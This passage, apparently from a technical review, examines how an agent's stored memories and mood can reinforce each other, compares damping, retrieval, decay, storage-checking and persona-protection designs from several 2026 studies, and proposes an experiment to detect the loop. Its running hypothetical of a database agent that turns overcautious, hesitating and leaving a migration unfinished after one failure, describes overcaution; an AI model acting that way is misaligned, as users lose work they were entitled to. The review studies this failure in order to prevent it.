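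Neither test shows whether memory causes the drift. To find out, researchers would need to swap the retrieved records, as in the test in the first section, and clear the context between sessions so that only the memory store carries over. If drift keeps growing in copies that retrieve their own records, but not in copies that receive records from an agent that hasn't drifted, the agents' own records are causing it. If both groups level off at the same point, the cause is more likely to be the task, the prompt or the model's training.

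## Ways to weaken the loop

A designer could weaken the loop by damping the agent's state, changing what it retrieves, checking what it stores, or limiting how far its memories can change its self-description. Most of these measures come from work on other problems, so the evidence that they would stop a mood-driven memory loop is indirect. Each can also hinder learning, because the agent learns through the same influences that sustain the loop.

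### Damping the state

Subaharan (2026), in *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, gave a language model an explicit mood and varied how strongly the mood resisted change. The mood $a_t$ has three numbers, for valence, arousal and dominance. After each turn, a program scores the emotional words in the conversation to produce a signal $\hat a_t$, and the mood follows it:

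$$u_{t+1} = \mu u_t + (1-\mu)(\hat a_t - a_t), \qquad a_{t+1} = a_t + u_{t+1}$$

Here $u_t$ is the mood's latest change, and $\mu$ is its inertia, which ranges from 0 to just under 1. The program describes the current mood in the model's next prompt.

With no inertia, the mood copies the latest signal, so if the signal drops from 0 to −0.5 and stays there, the mood does too. With $\mu$ at 0.8, the mood reaches only −0.10 after one turn, but its momentum carries it down to −0.74 by the sixth. With $\mu$ at 0.95, its lowest point is −0.85, on the thirteenth turn. Inertia therefore reduces an agent's response to a single harsh remark but can exaggerate its response to a long run of them.

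Subaharan ran a small model through one scripted 25-turn conversation, which turned hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. A run counted as a recovery if valence rose above zero after its lowest point. Hysteresis is the area between the falling and rising parts of the mood curve, so a larger value means the mood depended more on its own past.

| Mood rule | Runs that recovered | Hysteresis |
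|---|---|---|
| No stored mood | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| Stored mood, μ = 0 | 5 of 5 | 4.36 |
| Stored mood, μ = 0.8 | 5 of 5 | 6.85 |
| Stored mood, μ = 0.95 | 0 of 5 | 21.19 |

Subaharan's results hardly show the abrupt emotional reversals that the paper's introduction attributes to agents without inertia. Valence stayed near zero when the agent had no stored mood, so there was little to recover from. The agent with a stored mood but no inertia had the shallowest dip of the three and recovered every time.

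High inertia locked the agent into a low mood, though perhaps only for the length of the test. When the signal is steady, these equations make the mood oscillate around it, and at $\mu$ = 0.95 one full cycle takes about 28 turns. Subaharan acknowledges that a longer conversation might show a recovery. The results barely varied between runs even though the model's replies were partly random, so the script probably affected the mood much more than the replies did. The agent also had no memory store.

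In the toy model, a memory loop locks in when $\beta$ is above one, however slowly the state moves, so inertia wouldn't prevent it. Adding a steady pull towards neutral can stop the loop from locking in. With $\beta$ at 1.5 and $\alpha$ at 0.5, a slightly low state moves 25% further from neutral with each pass. If the state also loses 30% of its strength each time, it moves 5% closer to neutral instead. The moods in Sentipolis fade in roughly this way. But an agent whose caution has faded overnight will be too bold if the database is still unreliable on Wednesday.

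### Changing what the agent retrieves

*PsychoAgent* recommends capping repeated retrieval and letting unsupported salience decay, but its experiments tested neither.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) comes closest to testing a cap. It examines small models that repeat a tool call just after being shown that it failed. Preventing the model from generating the same action again cut exact repeats from 31% to 8% and the share of runs caught in loops from 29% to 12%. Task success didn't improve, partly because 18% of the model's actions were ordinary prose instead of the tool calls the software required.

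A cap on how often each memory can be retrieved could have a similar weakness. If the database agent has twenty failure notes and can retrieve each one twice, it can retrieve failure notes forty times before the cap forces it to use other memories. The cap would stop the agent from fixating on one memory, as the ACT-R models do, but not from favouring one kind of memory. It could also block a record that the agent needs every day, such as a rule against touching the production database.

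Some memory systems do the opposite of a cap. In *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026), the weight of a stored fact falls with the number of turns $\Delta t$ since its last reinforcement:

$$w = e^{-\lambda \Delta t}, \qquad \lambda = \lambda_0\, e^{-0.15k}$$

The base rate $\lambda_0$ depends on the type of fact, and $k$ is the number of times the system has retrieved it. The system deletes an ordinary fact after 46 turns if it has never retrieved the fact, but after 206 turns if it has retrieved it ten times. This rule makes sense for useful facts, but it would also preserve a gloomy note because a gloomy agent kept retrieving it.

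*PreCoMem* (2026), a memory system for dialogue agents, makes decay depend on evidence instead. If a hypothesis gets no support for $n$ turns in a row, its confidence is multiplied by $e^{-\gamma n(n+1)/2}$. If $\gamma$ were 0.05, 47% of the original confidence would remain after five turns and 6% after ten. New support stops the decay, and a hypothesis becomes a fact only after repeated support. *PreCoMem* implements the kind of decay that *PsychoAgent* only proposes, but applies it to an agent's guesses rather than to emotional memories. Its effect depends heavily on what counts as support. If Tuesday's overcautious, unfinished job counts as evidence that migrations are dangerous, the agent can reinforce its own guess.

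Memories can decay without being deleted. *Memory That Looks Forward* (2026) describes a system that uses salience to rank memories but never to remove them, because deleting memories by importance tends to lose constraints first, and a deleted memory can't return by itself. The system multiplies a memory's similarity to the query by $1 + 0.3s$, where $s$ is its salience from 0 to 1, so a memory with a similarity of 0.2 can score at most 0.26. Adding salience to similarity instead filled the results with important but irrelevant memories. A multiplier of the same form could limit the influence of mood in a system that needs some emotional recall.

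A more forceful option is to include records that don't match the agent's state. Suppose the toy agent has a balanced store, a $\beta$ of 1.5 and room for five records. If it chooses two of the five without regard to its state, its effective $\beta$ falls to 0.9, which is low enough for the loop to fade. Choosing just one of the five to match the opposite mood has the same effect.

Retrieving an opposing record is still only a proposal for language-model agents. The human evidence is mixed. Some people lift a low mood by recalling happy events, but training people to recall positive words relieved depression no better than neutral training. Some models may also resist dilution, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in the tests of tool settings, so one success among four failures might change little. An opposing record also takes the place of one that might have been more useful, and a record of past success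 is misleading if the database really is failing.

### Checking what the agent stores

Lam and colleagues propose a less drastic approach than discarding guidance after every task, as Anti-Persistence does. In their design, called Stability and Safety Governed Memory (SSGM), the agent can still update its memory, but separate software checks the updates and keeps a permanent log of raw observations as a trusted record. SSGM measures drift as

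$$\delta = 1 - \cos\big(E(M_T),\ E(K)\big)$$

where $E$ turns text into an embedding, $M_T$ is the memory after $T$ updates, and $K$ is the truth, which the log approximates. Before the system accepts an update $\Delta M$, it checks for contradictions with a protected set of core facts:

$$M_t = \begin{cases} M_{t-1} \cup \Delta M & \text{if } \Delta M \text{ is consistent with the core facts} \\ M_{t-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

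Every $N$ updates, the system also replays the log and corrects the memory. If each update adds an error of at most $\epsilon$, drift can't exceed about $N\epsilon$ plus any error the correction leaves behind. With an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 and a correction every 50 updates, the limit is about 0.05 plus that remaining error.

This guarantee doesn't hold in a self-reinforcing loop, where errors grow. If the first error were 0.001 and each later one were 10% larger than the last, the errors from 50 updates could add up to 1.16.

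The checks would also miss much of what might sustain a loop. The statement "is cautious by nature" probably doesn't contradict any of the database agent's core facts. The log accurately records Tuesday's hesitation, so replaying the log wouldn't remove the example. SSGM filters out stale memories when the agent reads from its store, but the decay function it adopts measures a memory's age from its last successful retrieval, so a memory that the loop keeps retrieving would stay fresh.

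SSGM is a conceptual design, and Lam and colleagues present its effect on drift as a hypothesis for others to test. They expect its checks to slow the agent down, and warn that strict checks could make the agent reject a user's new address because it conflicts with the old one.

Liu and Zhao measured how badly such checks can go wrong by asking models to verify a memory along with up to four additional statements, all of them true. The memory stayed the same, so the verdict on it should not have changed. With four additional statements, the share of memories that Qwen admitted fell only from 99.4% to 98.1%, but Llama's fell from 97.4% to 35.5% and Gemma's from 93.3% to 2.6%. A gate that strict would limit drift mainly by preventing the agent from storing new memories.

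### Protecting the self-description

Because accumulated memories can outlast a restored self-description, as in Tallam's experiment, some newer designs limit the authority of memories over the persona.

*AutoPersonas* (Li, 2026) describes a failure called self-locking in simulated characters that live from day to day without a user. The character's current state shapes the prompt, the prompt shapes the next events, and the system treats those events as evidence for the same state. The character can have new experiences every day and still never make a decision or leave its usual places. Li's remedy is to treat memory as evidence about the character that can't directly change its present state. An event changes the state only after a review, and small events have to accumulate first.

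To measure the problem, Li had eight models each generate 40 days of one character's life, with five events a day, without the AutoPersonas design. Between 79% and 88% of the events repeated an earlier theme. Making one model's output more random didn't widen its range of actions. A real person's diary would also often repeat themes, so these percentages are hard to interpret without a human baseline.

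Li then compared two versions of the full system over 40 days. Adding a component that introduces fresh events cut the repetition rate from 61.8% to 39.4% and raised the number of themes from 55 to 103. Repetition fell even though the new version generated more events, which would normally increase it. But Li ran each version only once and withholds the component's workings as a trade secret. The comparison shows that new material can reduce repetition, but it didn't test the rule about memory as evidence or measure mood.

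Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergi-PersonaOS*, apply a similar rule in more detail. (This is a different team from the one behind Sentipolis.) Their system keeps a character's enduring beliefs $B_k$ separate from its current state $Z_t$:

$$E_t = X_t \cup \text{Retrieve}(M_t, X_t, B_k), \qquad Z_t = F(B_k, Z_{t-1}, E_t)$$

$X_t$ is the current situation, $M_t$ is the memory store and $E_t$ is the evidence for this turn. The previous state $Z_{t-1}$ affects the new state but isn't an input to retrieval. As written, the design therefore removes the direct link from state to recall, although a revised belief can still influence what the character remembers.

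The rules for revising beliefs address several problems that could sustain a loop. Repeated summaries of one event count as a single piece of evidence. If the system has advised the character to behave in a certain way, the resulting behaviour can't support a revision without independent evidence. The database agent, for example, couldn't cite Tuesday's hesitation as proof of a cautious nature, because the system had advised it on Monday to take more care. Before accepting a revision, the system also tests two frozen copies of the character that differ only in the belief under review.

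Fu and colleagues tried the system on dialogue from all 141 episodes of the television comedy *Young Sheldon*. They built the character from the first season and reviewed its beliefs after each of the other six. A language model rated the replies from 0 to 5:

| Version | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Current dialogue only | 2.77 |
| Fixed persona from the first season | 4.45 |
| Full system | 4.48 |

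Having a persona made a large difference to these general ratings, but updating it added almost nothing. The updates did have some effect in situations designed to test them. After the third season, for example, a measure of whether the character showed the intended change rose from 0.43 to 0.96.

The system accepted a revision at all six reviews, so the test never showed whether it would reject a bad one. On a small memory test, the system did worst at rejecting events that had never happened, scoring 0.63. The same model produced and judged the replies. Most importantly for a feedback loop, the scripts were fixed, so nothing the simulated Sheldon said could change what happened in the next episode.

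### Stability and learning

An agent can't learn from memories that don't influence it. If the database agent needs three independent failures before it changes its approach, it will rightly ignore a single failure caused by bad luck. But when the database really breaks, the agent will lock customers out three times before it adapts.

*Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (Ding and Wu, 2026) tested both sides of this trade-off in six memory systems. Each of 56 short episodes established a fact and then presented either a valid update or weak evidence, such as a rumour. Plasticity is the percentage of questions a system answered correctly when it should have updated the fact, and stability is the percentage when it should have kept the fact.

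| System | Plasticity | Stability | Questions about sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 91.1% | 85.7% | 64.5% |
| Cognee | 75.0% | 88.4% | 64.5% |
| LangMem | 63.4% | 67.0% | 46.8% |
| Graphiti | 58.9% | 66.1% | 41.9% |
| MemoryOS | 54.5% | 66.1% | 33.9% |
| Mem0 | 28.6% | 54.5% | 17.7% |

Systems that scored higher on stability mostly scored higher on plasticity too, which suggests that making memory more stable need not make it less plastic. Only A-MEM and Cognee show a trade-off, and their stability scores differ by about three questions. Systems that did well on both measures also tended to remember where a fact had come from, partly because questions about sources count towards the stability and plasticity scores. Still, an agent that has forgotten whether a claim came from a user or a rumour has little basis for deciding whether to believe it.

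This suggests that keeping the source of each memory is a better first step for designers than making memories harder to change. The database agent should learn from Monday to wait for the backup to finish, and it can do so without becoming overly cautious about every migration if the record includes its source and circumstances.

### A test that could detect the loop

Researchers could test for the loop by making many copies of one agent and varying how the agent's state affects retrieval and whether it stores new records. In Du's equations, they would change the retrieval function $R$ and switch the update procedure $U$ on or off. State-matched retrieval would favour records with the same tone as the agent's state, state-blind retrieval would ignore the state, and state-opposed retrieval would favour records with the opposite tone. Testing each type with and without storing new records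 would give six groups.

Every copy would start with ten records of success and ten of failure, and work through the same tasks. Because the store would start so small, 40 new records would make up two-thirds of it, so write-back could have a visible effect. For each task, all the groups would use the same search query and choose five records from the same shortlist, to keep relevance about equal. The researchers would also fix the outcome of each task in advance, because otherwise a timid agent could cause real failures, and its low state might be a reasonable response to them.

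After each session, a separate model would rate the agent's state from the transcript, and the program would put that rating in the next session's prompt. Without that rating, the copies with write-back off could not carry their state forward. To create the disturbance, the program would falsely lower the rating once, before the second session, for half the copies in each group.

The main measure would be the gap in state between the disturbed and undisturbed copies. In the toy model with $\beta$ at 1.5, a gap of 0.10 grows to about 0.29 after five passes with state-matched retrieval and shrinks to 0.003 with state-blind retrieval. Researchers should also measure behaviour, such as how often the agent stops to ask for confirmation, since a change in tone may not affect its work. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 0.3, detecting a gap of 0.10 would take about 140 copies of each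 kind per group, or roughly 1,700 runs in all.

| What happens to the gap | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Grows with state-matched retrieval only, whether write-back is on or off | Biased recall is enough to sustain the loop |
| Grows only with state-matched retrieval and write-back together | The loop needs both biased recall and new records |
| Grows with write-back on, whatever the retrieval rule | The loop runs through what the agent writes, without needing biased recall |
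| Grows or persists in all six groups | Something other than these two links, such as the rating in the prompt, sustains the change |
| Fades in every group, but most slowly with state-matched retrieval | Biased recall delays recovery, with a loop gain below one |
| Fades at the same rate in every group | State-dependent recall has no detectable effect on recovery |

Retrieval that ignores the agent's state might not stop a loop, because the agent could still rely on some records more than others, as with the self-graded memories in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*. If a low state led the agent to label failures as especially important lessons, those records could gain influence even if it retrieved them no more often. Hiding these labels from some copies of the agent would show whether they mattered.

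State-opposed retrieval could also backfire. If disturbed copies got worse after reading about past successes, the contrast might be lowering their state, as can happen when depressed people ask why life is no longer so good. If their state swung from low to high and back, the correction would be too strong.

Growth in the state-matched groups would show that a loop can form when someone builds the bias into retrieval, but not that ordinary agents have one. To test ordinary agents, the researchers would need additional copies that wrote their own search queries, with no emotional term in the retrieval formula. If a disturbance grew in those copies but faded when they instead received the records that undisturbed copies had retrieved, ordinary retrieval would be sustaining the loop.
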